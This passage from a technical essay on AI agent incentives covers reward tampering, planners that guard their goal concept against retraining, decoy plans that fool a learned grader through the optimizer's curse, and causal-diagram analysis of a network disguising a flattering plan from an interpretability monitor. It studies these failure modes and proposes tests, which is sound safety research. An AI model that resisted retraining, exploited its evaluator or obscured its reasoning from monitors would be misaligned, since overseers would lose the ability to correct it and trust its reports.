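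v(i) = ( uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i) uₜ ) / ( 1 − γ^(t−i+1) ),

where u is the utility at each step and γ is the discount factor. The division puts short and long stretches of history on the same scale. For example, with γ = ½ and a utility of 1 at every step, two steps give 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, which is also the sum over an endless future. The agent treats these values as observations, learns a model that predicts them from its actions, and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

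The agent looks only as far ahead as its next action, so it needs no assumptions about what it will be like later. If good results tended to follow buying more memory, the model will favour buying it. Hibbard cites work on chess programs that found an approximate relation between search depth and playing strength, which lets one predict an improved program's strength before building it. By contrast, he notes that an earlier framework by Orseau and Ring, in which the environment computes a new agent at every step, offers no way to find the probabilities it requires.

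Hibbard proposes a training stage in which designers force the agent to improve itself, protect itself and suffer damage, so that it learns how each of these affects its results. Training of this kind leads to the third row of the table of objectives. The agent learns how valuable its parts are to it, which can give it reasons to guard them.

He is aware of the conflict this creates with correction. His agent's utility function comes from human values, and its program updates that function as people change. If the agent plans with today's values, it may try to remove the updates from its program. If it plans with the updated values, it has a reason to make people easier to please. Hibbard chooses the updated values and adds a filter. For each past action, the agent compares how people at some later time n would rate the results with how people just before the action would have rated the same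 results:

δ(n) = later people's rating − earlier people's rating.

Under his strictest condition, the agent gives an action a value of 0 if δ(n) is positive at any later time. Suppose people would have rated an action's results at 2 beforehand, but the action changes those people so that they now rate the results at 5. Then δ is 3, and the agent gives the action a value of 0. Two weaker conditions use only the average or the trend of δ.

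The filter deals with the most obvious way of inflating the score, but it would also reject teaching someone to enjoy music, because the person's higher rating afterwards comes from a change in the person. Since it compares people's ratings at different times, it doesn't obviously catch an action that alters the program computing those ratings. The agent would need some further protection for its evaluator to prevent that.

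### How safe is a planner with no self-model?

According to the table, a planner with no self-model has no reason to inflate or preserve its concept, but there are three problems with treating it as the safest choice.

A planner whose model leaves out its own computer can damage that computer by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Suppose a shortcut past the rock saves time worth 0.1 diamonds but carries a 10% risk of destroying the computer, which would otherwise collect 20 diamonds. The expected loss is 2 diamonds, but the planner counts only the gain of 0.1 and takes the shortcut. Designers can protect the computer in other ways, such as lowering the planner's score whenever it drives near rocks, but they have to foresee each danger.

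Training can also reinforce tampering that the planner never planned. Suppose a planner leans on the panel by accident, its concept gives a 10, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever the planner just did. After enough repetitions, it will press the panel regularly, although nothing in its world model explains why. In the REALab simulator, the standard agents learned from rewards alone to disturb the blocks that stored their feedback. In a comment on *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a reader similarly argues that companies reduce their taxes over the years by predicting, trying things and learning, without a perfect model of tax law.

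This route depends on where the training signal comes from. If the altered concept supplies it, pressing the panel earns 10. If a separate copy of the original concept supplies it, pressing the panel earns nothing and the habit fades. A designer can check this by looking for a path from the planner's moves to its training signal in the designer's diagram, not the planner's.

The third problem is that a planner may not stay ignorant of its own internals. A world model trained to predict can improve by using any information that helps it predict, and in the real world that can include information about the computer it runs on. A robot that predicts room temperature has to account for the heat of its own processor, and one that predicts its own arm's movements has to learn something about its later choices. Language models' training text can include descriptions of similar systems, and researchers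 have measured how much such models have learned about themselves.

When a planner gains a self-model, it moves down the table without any change to its objective. A planner that maximises its present concept's score gains a reason to preserve the concept once it starts to predict its own later choices, while one that maximises the concept's future output gains a reason to inflate that output. In the work-or-guard example, the first planner changes its behaviour when it assigns the retraining a probability above 1/3, and the second when it assigns the inflating move a probability above 1/7. Until then, each planner works in every episode, so its behaviour gives no warning. Tests on an early version of a planner may therefore reveal little about a later version that has learned more.

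An ignoring objective avoids this third problem because it is meant to work however much the planner knows. It doesn't protect the planner from accidents, and it works only if training produces a planner with that objective.

### Do capable agents have to model themselves?

If capable agents had to learn a model of their own internals, designers could not rely on the agents' ignorance of those internals. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result that seems to support this premise: an agent that continues to do well after many different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

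Their proof reads the model off the agent's behaviour. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 for correctly predicting rain or sun, and it rains on 80% of days. Now tell the forecaster that a machine will force sunshine with probability q. The chance of rain becomes 0.8(1 − q), so an optimal forecaster switches its prediction from rain to sun when q passes 0.375. Someone who observes only the switching point can recover the original chance of rain as

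0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of variables. If the agent responds optimally to every mixture of such changes, then in almost all cases its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. If the agent always scores within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In simulations with 1,000 randomly generated environments, the recovered models were less accurate when the agents were allowed larger shortfalls.

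One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge risks well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The theorems do not apply to the agent's own concept because they cover only what Richens and Everitt call unmediated tasks, in which the decision affects no variable that in turn affects the utility. The forecaster's task is unmediated because the prediction does not change the weather. Tampering is excluded because the planner's move changes the concept, which then changes the score. Even an ordinary Markov decision process falls outside the theorems, since its actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorems can be extended, because the restriction is mainly there to simplify the proofs.

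Richens and co-authors argued in 2025 that agents able to reach a wide range of goals over many steps must also have learned a predictive model of their environment. Actions in such tasks do affect what comes later. But the conclusion is again about the environment, and whoever applies it has to decide whether the environment includes the agent's own concept.

If an extended theorem treated the concept as another variable on the path to the utility, the agent would also have to perform well after changes to that variable. A considering planner might meet this condition, because it guards its concept whenever retraining would reduce the number of diamonds it gets. An ignoring planner would not, because it works even when it knows that the retraining will come, and so gets 2 fewer diamonds than it could have, as judged by its original concept. The theorem would not establish what the ignoring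 planner knows about itself.

Such results would also not establish that a planner uses its self-model to plan. The theorems show that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, but a policy can contain that information even if nothing in the agent searches through possible futures. An outside observer could not distinguish a trained habit of guarding from a deliberate plan to guard.

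The proof's method nevertheless suggests a test. A designer could tell a planner that working leads to retraining with probability p, and vary p. If the planner switches from working to guarding near p = 1/3, it takes into account how retraining would affect its later choices. If it never switches, it may have no self-model, ignore what its self-model implies, or not believe the designer.

How much an agent learns about itself probably depends on the changes it has to cope with. An agent trained only on a task in the outside world can do well without any model of its own internals. If it is also trained to keep working through memory faults, processor failures and software updates, it has to learn how those changes affect it to do so reliably.

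## Plans that fool a concept without changing it

A planner that leaves its diamond concept alone can still exploit the concept's mistakes. Suppose the concept scores imagined layouts of the goal area, and the planner has two plans. One puts 1 diamond in the goal area, and the concept scores it at 1. The other is a decoy that puts no diamonds there, only pieces of cut glass arranged so that the concept counts them as 5 diamonds. The planner's world model correctly predicts the position of every piece, and the concept scores this prediction at 5.

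| | Honest plan | Decoy plan |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | 1 | 0 |
| Concept parameters afterwards | unchanged | unchanged |
| Camera image afterwards | accurate | accurate |
| Present concept's score of the predicted layout | 1 | 5 |

The planner builds the decoy. It has no reason to retrain its concept or falsify its observations, because it scores predicted layouts with its current concept. The glass is really there, but the concept misclassifies it.

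Like the agent that pushes glass into the goal area to fool a faulty detector, this planner exploits its evaluator's mistake without tampering with the evaluator. Exploitation requires different defences from tampering. Designers can detect a retrained concept by comparing its parameters with a saved copy, or prevent retraining by making the memory read-only. Neither measure helps against the decoy, because the saved copy makes the same mistake.

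The path criterion does not detect plans that fool the concept. The planner's diagram contains A₁ → L₂ → U and Θ₁ᶜ → U, where A₁ is the planner's move, L₂ is the layout that follows, and Θ₁ᶜ denotes the parameters of the present concept. No arrow leads from A₁ to Θ₁ᶜ, so the planner has no instrumental control incentive on its present concept. That result is correct, but it doesn't imply that the concept's scores are accurate.

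Exploitation can also give a planner a reason to tamper. Suppose the designers notice the glass and intend to retrain the concept before the planner's second move, so that glass scores 0. A considering planner then has a reason to block the retraining, because its current concept gives a score of only 1 to the honest plan it would follow after retraining.

### Taking the choice of plan as the decision

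Before it moves, the planner chooses one of the plans it has imagined. Let P be that choice, L̂ the layout that the world model predicts for the chosen plan, and U the present concept's score of L̂. The diagram then contains

P → L̂ → U, Θ₁ᶜ → U and P → L₂ → N₂,

where L₂ is the layout that the plan really produces and N₂ is the number of diamonds in it.

This diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the predicted layout, and the example has one. If the planner chose the decoy but the predicted layout were that of the honest plan, the score would fall from 5 to 1. The diamonds have no path to the score, so any diamonds the planner produces are a side effect of choosing a plan that scores well. This diagram thus shows, as the first did not, that the planner serves its designers only as far as its predictions and its concept are accurate.

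The diagram doesn't show how accurate a planner's concept is. A planner with a perfect concept, whose score always equals the number of diamonds, has the same diagram as a planner whose concept can be fooled. The two differ in their structural functions, which the graph leaves out. The graph also omits how widely the planner searches, because the available plans are the possible values of P, and adding a decoy plan to them adds no arrow.

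The diagram also doesn't show where an error arises, which affects whether experience will correct it. Suppose a faulty map leads the world model to predict 5 diamonds behind a wall. The planner digs there and finds nothing, and its concept gives the real layout a score of 0. The gap between the predicted and actual scores is evidence that the map is wrong. With the glass, the concept gives a score of 5 both before and after the planner acts, so there is no gap to learn from.

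### Wider search finds more errors

If a planner estimates the value of many plans and picks the highest estimate, it tends to pick a plan that it has overestimated. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, grows with the number of plans.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 plans the planner might think of, 1 is a decoy that scores 5 and yields nothing. Another 10 are good plans that yield 3 diamonds, and the remaining 989 yield 1. The concept scores all the honest plans correctly. If the planner thinks of n plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, it can expect

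3 × 0.999ⁿ − 2 × 0.989ⁿ

diamonds.

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a decoy | Expected score | Expected diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 18% | 3.14 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.26 | 1.10 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 4.99 | 0.02 |

More search helps at first, because it finds the good plans. Beyond about 200 plans, the planner loses more to decoys than it gains. The expected score keeps rising, so designers who watch only the score would see steady improvement.

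A Bayesian remedy is to distrust very high scores in proportion to how rare such good plans are. Suppose the planner believes that 1 plan in 10,000 truly yields 5 diamonds and that 1 in 1,000 is a decoy. A plan that scores 5 is then genuine with probability 1/11 and yields about 0.45 diamonds on average, so the honest plan is better. But if the planner wrongly believes that only 1 plan in 100,000 is a decoy, it expects about 4.5 diamonds and builds the decoy. The remedy needs an accurate estimate of the concept's errors, and a wide search will find the cases where that estimate is wrong. It also helps only a planner that wants diamonds, because one that wants a high score has no reason to correct the score.

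The risk that a system will exploit its evaluator depends partly on how designers use the evaluator. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model that oversees it if the helper's output directly supplies its training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system is optimized for a goal largely independent of that output, as when the helper only inspects the system's internals for signs of unwanted goals. The risk also depends on the main system's ability, including how much computation it can use to find an exploit. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it suggests that using a diamond concept to check a planner is safer than using it as the planner's target.

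### The argument against aiming at a grader

A series of online essays from 2022 uses the optimizer's curse to argue against a whole class of designs. The essays divide a planner into an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them. A grader-optimizer is a planner whose main or only goal is to maximise the grader's output. The grader can be a learned concept, a model of a person's judgement or a formula. It need not be a physical object, so the argument is separate from the one about tampering. For instance, a planner could maximise the rating that Albert Einstein would have given its plan after thinking it over.

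The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The actor ranks plans only by the grader's output. If a plan with no diamonds scores higher than a plan with many, the actor prefers it.
2. Any grader that people can realistically build will overrate some plans.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With 10 options at each step, there are already 10 billion ten-step plans, and some plans in so large a space will exploit the grader's worst errors.
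4. A capable actor will find such plans, especially if it can work out how the grader arrives at its scores.
5. The actor will therefore choose plans that score highly for reasons unrelated to diamonds.

On this view, designers who build a grader-optimizer have aligned it to evaluations of diamonds instead of to diamonds. The two goals lead to the same plans while the actor is weak, but to different plans as it becomes more capable.

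The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The essays' main author is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. He points out that the difficulty looks the same for simple goals, such as planting flowers, as for complicated ones, and takes this as a sign that the problem is the design, not the complexity of what people want.

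A grader that gives 1 to a single plan written down in advance and 0 to everything else has no errors to find, so no plan can fool it. The author accepts this exception and restricts his claim to cases where the planner has to find a plan that its designers could not have specified themselves.

Simple repairs to the grader help only a little. If designers cap the score at 1, the decoy ties with the honest plan, and the planner's choice depends on how it breaks ties and on how many bad plans also reach the cap. One commenter suggested that realistic planners, being uncertain about the future, choose at random but favor higher scores. If the chance of choosing a plan is proportional to e raised to its score, then without the cap the planner still picks the decoy over the honest plan about 98% of the time.

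### A concept that influences choices

The author's alternative is a planner that uses its diamond concept to make decisions without treating the concept's output as its goal. He illustrates the difference with two versions of a schoolboy whose mother wants him to work hard. One wants to carry out whatever plan his model of his mother would rate most highly, while the other wants to work hard.

Both boys study at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves being near him. The first boy starts spending time near the gym teacher. As the boy becomes more capable, he finds larger rating errors, until he discovers meaningless scribbles that his model of his mother rates at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such errors, because exploiting them would not count as hard work.

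The author thinks of a value as a large collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. One might be "if a plan can easily be changed to yield more diamonds, change it". If training failed to instil this one, the planner would miss some opportunities, but it would not start building decoys. He sketches a planner of this kind, which begins with an empty plan and thinks of five possible changes. It adopts the first that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, then thinks of five more, and stops when it finds no improvement.

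Such a planner can also predict the results of its own search. Suppose it knows the proportions behind the table of search widths. It will consider about 200 plans and stop if it judges ways of searching by the diamonds they lead to, but it will consider as many plans as it can if it judges them by the score. The concept and the decoys are the same in both cases, but only the second planner has a reason to seek out the decoys. The first may still find one by accident. The author grants that the hard-working boy, for example, might badly misjudge the risk and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more diligent.

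He also distinguishes an evaluator of diamonds from an evaluator of that evaluator's output. The first asks the world model how many diamonds a plan will yield. The second asks what number the diamond evaluator will give. This is the difference between a goal about the world and a goal about an activation, applied to imagined plans. Whether it helps with the glass depends on what the rest of the world model knows:

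| What the planner asks about each plan | Honest plan | Decoy, if the world model knows that glass is not diamond | Decoy, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many diamonds will there be? | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| What will the diamond evaluator's output be? | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The first planner avoids the decoy only if its world model contains better information about diamonds than the evaluator does. Otherwise, both planners prefer the decoy once they consider it, and the first is safer only if it is less likely to consider the decoy.

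### Do the same errors return?

Another AI safety researcher accepted that a planner may exploit a faulty grader but doubted that the alternative escapes the underlying problem, because designers can make the same mistakes when they instil the value. If they mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the planner for it, they may instil a value for pictures of diamonds. If they reward thoughts about making pretty, transparent rocks, the planner may later cover everything in clear quartz. In both cases the planner would be pursuing what it values rather than fooling itself, but its values would not be the ones its designers intended.

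The author replied that values need not be perfect. Two people who love their mothers do so in somewhat different ways, and neither has to match an exact standard. He argued that a grader has much less room for error, because one large mistake anywhere in the space of plans is enough to decide the outcome. The critic answered that a grader need not be perfect either, as long as the actor cannot exploit its errors. He also thought the comparison concerned the wrong kind of imperfection, since losing one influence out of thousands may well be harmless, but an influence that favours quartz directs the whole search towards quartz.

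The critic made a similar point about considering only a few plans. If a planner chooses among three plans, some process has already selected those three from an enormous number of possibilities, and the planner will not be very capable unless that process favours good plans. The designers' problem then moves from the grader to the generator. The author agreed that the generator matters and used this to defend his distinction. He argued that a planner rewarded in training for high evaluations will have learned habits such as studying the evaluator, while one rewarded for diamonds will have learned about mining. The critic thought this supported his own view, because it makes safety depend on the history of rewards, which the essays' case against grader-optimizers had set aside.

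A second commenter worried about how much searching an AI system would do. People consider few plans at a time and still fall for scams, cults and harmful ideologies, some of which they invent while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter dangerous ideas at least as often. The author accepted that such ideas may be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that his planner would at least be trying to avoid them.

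### Graders that look for tricks

The critic also proposed a grader that reflects on the plans it receives. It could examine each plan along with the reasoning behind it, or even the actor's whole training history. It could then give a low score to any plan meant to trick it, and to any plan that would make the actor more intelligent without also improving the grader. In the glass example, the actor's reasoning would presumably include the fact that glass is cheaper than diamonds and scores higher, and a grader that read this could reject the plan.

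The author remained pessimistic because a grader usually scores one plan at a time, without information about how it would score the others. Someone rating a plan to help at a soup kitchen has no obvious way to decide whether it deserves 20 or 0.1, and an actor can exploit the resulting inconsistency. He also objected to building a system in which one part tries to deceive another, since designers then have to spend effort on defences that a different design might not need. The critic replied that he was proposing to use a strong grader to oversee training. If this happened to produce a grader-optimizer, he would be comfortable with it, provided the grader was good enough. He thought that designers would need much the same oversight to instil the right values in the author's kind of planner.

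Another researcher, who agreed with parts of both positions, thought that the essays conflated two claims. The first is that a planner has one part that generates plans and another that scores them, which is true of almost any planner. The second is that the planner's world model also represents the scoring part, and that the planner aims to make the represented score high, like a hedonist who thinks about how to feel good about his own thoughts. The essays' author said that he objected only to making the second kind of planner a goal of training. He revised the first essay to say that a planner can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer.

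This clarification makes the argument more plausible but also narrower. A planner needs a self-model to aim at its own represented score, but it can build the glass decoy without one, by searching widely and choosing the plan with the highest score. The essays also treat exhaustive search as a danger in itself, so they cover the decoy through the optimizer's curse rather than through the planner's motives.

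The same researcher argued that graders are most likely to fail if designers specify them from outside and never update them, if they judge plans only by their consequences, and if they face many strange plans. A grader might do better if it developed gradually as the actor's plans became more ambitious and if it marked down suspicious-looking plans. He also observed that the author's planner seems free of internal conflict only because the description leaves out its designers. If its concept of a diamond differs from theirs, what it regards as a clever new way of making diamonds is, to them, the exploitation of an error.

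### What would decide between the positions

The author and the critic never agreed on a definition of a grader-optimizer. The author admitted he could not give one that separated all the cases he had in mind, and relied on examples instead. A test therefore has to compare particular designs.

Researchers could train two planners with equally accurate diamond concepts, rewarding the first for a fixed evaluator's output and the second for real diamonds. They could then let each planner consider more and more plans, and count the diamonds independently. If the author is right, the first planner's diamonds should eventually fall as its search widens, as in the table of search widths, while the second's should fall much less, if at all. If the critic is right, the second planner should go wrong in similar ways, unless its designers supervised its training with an evaluator good enough to have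 worked for the first planner too. Adding an evaluator that reads the actor's reasoning would test his other claim, especially if the actor became more capable and the evaluator didn't.

Two experiments already described support part of this argument, the premise that optimization finds the errors of a fixed, learned evaluator. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent learned to sway a frozen model through the tone of its summaries. In REALab, an agent that trained against a tampering detector learned to evade it. In both cases, though, the evaluator supplied a training signal, while the essays are about what a trained planner aims at when it chooses. Neither experiment included a second planner with a goal about the world, so they do not show whether the author's alternative would have done better.

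## Which part of the system makes the decision

An instrumental control incentive is always defined relative to a decision, so a designer who marks the wrong node as the decision can reach the wrong conclusion about the agent's incentives. A trained neural network has at least three candidates for the decision: its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts; its activations, which are the values it computes from an input using those weights; and its outputs, which follow from the activations.

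Suppose a tool reads the activations and reports what the network seems to be planning, and a person scores the network partly on that report. The activations affect the report, but the outputs do not. If the designer draws the outputs as the decision, no path leads from the decision through the report to the score, and the diagram rules out an incentive to control the report. If the designer draws the activations as the decision, there is such a path. Both diagrams describe the same network, so the designer needs a test for what counts as a decision.

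### Mechanism nodes

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases such a test on adaptation. Roughly, they define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if its customers became more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

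A mechanised causal graph represents adaptation. It contains the ordinary variables, called object-level variables, and a mechanism node for each one that specifies how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a variable X is written X̃. A decision's mechanism is its decision rule, and a diamond detector's mechanism is the rule that turns the contents of the goal area into a number.

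Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, the physical law relating temperature to altitude is the same in every country. Decision rules break this assumption because they respond to the mechanisms downstream of them. An arrow from X̃ to D̃ means that a change in how X works would change the rule for D.

Changing a mechanism is different from changing a variable once. Suppose a mouse plays the same game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. It can adapt if the floor becomes more slippery in every round, but not if someone pushes it to the left in a single round after it has finished learning.

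### Finding the decision in a small graph

Kenton and colleagues work through a game of this kind. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one (X). The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and the mouse scores 1 if it gets the cheese (U). Going right therefore succeeds with probability

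0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know which variable is the decision can find out in three steps.

1. **Find the arrows.** For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, changes one and checks whether the other responds. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, going left succeeds with probability 0.7 and the mouse changes its rule, which gives the arrow Ũ → D̃. If the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way, the mouse also changes its rule, which gives X̃ → D̃. Changing the mouse's rule affects neither the ice nor the placing of the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.
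2. **Separate ends from means.** The experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse lands. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Nothing lies downstream of U, so the response to Ũ needs no such check. But it does disappear if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, which shows that the mouse was adapting for the sake of an effect of its choice. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow like Ũ → D̃ terminal.
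3. **Label the variables.** A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. D is therefore the decision, U the utility and X a chance variable.

They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent has a decision that can affect one of its utilities, and the diagram does not link different agents' decisions and utilities in a way that makes them look like one agent's.
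- Every agent learns of each change to a mechanism and responds optimally in every situation.
- An agent with several equally good rules always chooses among them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

The first assumption excludes assistance games, in which a robot and a person share a utility that only the person knows. The procedure labels the robot and the person as a single agent. The second assumption is hard for neural networks to meet, because training may fail to find the best response. A network may fail to adapt because it was trained badly, so a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

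### Outputs, activations or weights

The answer also depends on whether the experimenter lets the system train again. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the change. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when its design process is included. Likewise, a reinforcement-learning policy with frozen weights is usually not an agent, but the process that trains it is.

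Taking training into account, one can apply the definition to a network that always outputs the option with the highest final activation.

| Variables the designer includes | What retraining changes | The decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | how the outputs depend on the input | outputs |
| Activations and outputs | how the activations depend on the input | activations |
| Weights, activations and outputs | which weights the network has | weights |

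In the second row, retraining leaves the step from activations to outputs unchanged, because "choose the highest" is a fixed rule. In the third row, the arithmetic that computes activations from weights and input is also fixed. However, if the designer includes only the activations of an early layer, the weights of the later layers are part of the mechanism of the outputs. Retraining then changes the mechanisms of both the early activations and the outputs, so both are decisions.

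### Feedback based on a network's internals

Ward and colleagues apply the test to a person who gives feedback after seeing a network's behaviour and reading an interpretation of its internals. The internals affect the behaviour and the interpretation, which both affect the feedback.

To find the decision, they ask what would happen if the person rewarded something else. Training would produce different weights and activations, so an arrow runs from the person's feedback policy to the mechanism of the internals. The way behaviour follows from the internals would stay the same, so no such arrow runs to the mechanism of the behaviour. With these variables, only the internals can be the decision. The path

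internals → interpretation → feedback

then satisfies the graphical test, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the interpretation. Ward and colleagues conclude that the system has an incentive to obscure its thoughts.

Suppose training could produce any of three plans inside the network, with the following results:

| Internals | Behaviour | Interpretation | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
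| Honest plan | accurate answer | "honest" | 1 |
| Open plan to flatter | flattering answer | "manipulative" | 0 |
| Disguised plan to flatter | flattering answer | "honest" | 3 |

The disguised plan gets the most feedback. If the network kept that plan but the interpretation were what it would have been under the open plan, feedback would fall from 3 to 0, so the incentive exists in this model. A designer who treated the flattering answer as the decision would miss the incentive, because the answer doesn't affect the interpretation.

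A further test is to replace the interpreter. If a better one reports both plans to flatter as manipulative, the honest plan becomes the best, and retraining changes the internals. The interpretation therefore matters to the outcome of training, but only as a means, since the internals would stop responding to the interpreter if the feedback no longer depended on anything the network did.

Ward and colleagues argue from the diagram and report no experiment. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect in their loan experiment, where a model learned during training to convey nationality in ways that its text-reading monitor did not penalise.

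### When someone reads the concept

The same reasoning applies to a planner's diamond concept. The earlier results about planners that leave their concept alone assume the concept is private. This assumption still holds if someone reads the concept, but not if someone acts on what they learn from it.

Suppose an ignoring planner scores predicted diamonds with its present concept. It can dig, which yields 1 diamond, or use the move to change its concept so that the reading looks better. Inspectors will give the planner 3 diamonds if they like the reading, but they will not like the reading that its present concept produces.

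| First move | Diamonds if nobody acts on the reading | Diamonds if the inspectors act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dig | 1 | 1 |
| Change the concept | 0 | 3 |

When the inspectors act on the reading, the planner changes its concept. The new path is

A₁ → Θ₂ᶜ → reading → inspectors' response → diamonds → U.

The incentive to improve the reading works through the inspectors' choice, so an ignoring objective does not remove it. A considering planner has the same incentive, and it also has a reason to improve the reading without changing which stones the concept picks out. If it did so, the concept would look corrected to the inspectors, but the planner would keep choosing as before.

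If the reading contributes to the training signal, training can favour concepts that read well even if the planner's own diagram lacks this path.

How much pressure the reading puts on the concept depends on what designers do with it. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a faulty concept, and the reading catches 90% of the faulty ones without rejecting any good ones. If the designers discard every network that fails and train another, the chance that a network that passes is faulty is

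0.01 / (0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%.

Discarding networks that fail the reading selects for concepts that read well, but only among those that training happens to produce. Adding the reading to the reward makes training search for such concepts, and the rare faults that the reading misses may become common. Repeatedly adjusting the training method until networks pass falls somewhere in between. Designers therefore have good reason to keep at least one reading out of training, although their response to it will still break privacy in the strict sense.

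### Evaluators that learn

A learned evaluator causes a separate problem, because its mechanism can depend on other mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues return to the recommender that earns utility from predicted clicks, and suppose that the developers train the click predictor on past user data. If users reacted differently to posts, the data would differ, then the predictor, and then the recommender's policy. With H₂ for the changed opinions, the mechanised graph contains the path

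H̃₂ → Ũ → D̃.

The recommender therefore adapts to how its posts change people, which the ordinary diagram does not show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis on an ordinary diagram is reliable only if no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. A fixed formula for counting diamonds meets this condition. A diamond concept may not meet it if the planner's behaviour helped produce the training data, so the absence of a path in that diagram is weaker evidence of safety.

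A learned evaluator can also make its own decision. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The actor's utility is the estimate for the action it takes, and the critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the actual reward. Neither path to utility passes through the state of the world. Yet if digging earns 1 and rewiring a detector earns 10, an accurate critic learns these values and the actor rewires the detector. The researcher Paul Christiano raised actor-critic systems as an objection to incentive analysis in 2019, because a plausible diagram with only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the state or the reward.

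Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram leaves out the actor's decision, and that the single-agent test does not apply to a system with two agents. They suggest a coarser diagram in which one agent chooses an action that affects the state and then the reward. The expected incentive appears in this diagram, but they do not prove that the diagram is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) supplies the proof. It shows that one can translate the detailed model into the coarse one so that both predict the same results, including after changes to their mechanisms, and that the combined agent responds optimally to the actual reward.

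A planner and a diamond concept trained to predict reward form a similar pair. Together they behave like an agent with an incentive to control the reward, even though the planner, considered alone, may have no such incentive.

Not every group can be treated as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries in which a total of 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels, then predicted how pollution would respond to changes in the citizens' preferences. Compared with assuming no response, treating each country as an agent reduced the prediction error by 89% when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. They also prove that a part of a system cannot be an agent at the coarser level if none of the mechanisms within it responds to anything else, provided the coarser description keeps all the detail of what the part observes. The only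 exception is the trivial sense in which every variable is an agent with a constant utility.

### The choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to illustrate how the labels depend on which variables the graph includes. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer, and the reading is either correct or not. If the graph includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness instead, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility.

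Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that whether something is an agent at all depends on prior choices about its boundary, the causal variables, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adaptation. The boundary of a learning system could enclose every layer of its network or only the last few. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system, and proposes to identify agency by how a system processes information. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues but requires that the system can represent how actions lead to outcomes, which a test of adaptation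 does not examine directly.

This relativity seems less damaging to incentive analysis than it sounds. The three thermometer graphs give the same prediction for any experiment they can all describe, but they can't all be used to answer the same questions. A diagram without a node for the interpretation, for example, cannot show an incentive to control it. A designer worried about tampering should therefore include every part of the system that someone reads, trains or acts on, and draw whatever training adjusts as the decision.

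In the online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov raised a related objection, that the formalism does not specify which variables are object-level and which are mechanisms. He argued that a mechanism nobody can change or observe separately exists only in the modeller's imagination, and that mechanisms need not stay fixed during a round, since people can change their policy after a single event. Another commenter asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's co-authors replied that a repeated game gives a natural division, in which mechanisms are whatever persists from round to round. On this view, a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers.

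### The cost of retraining

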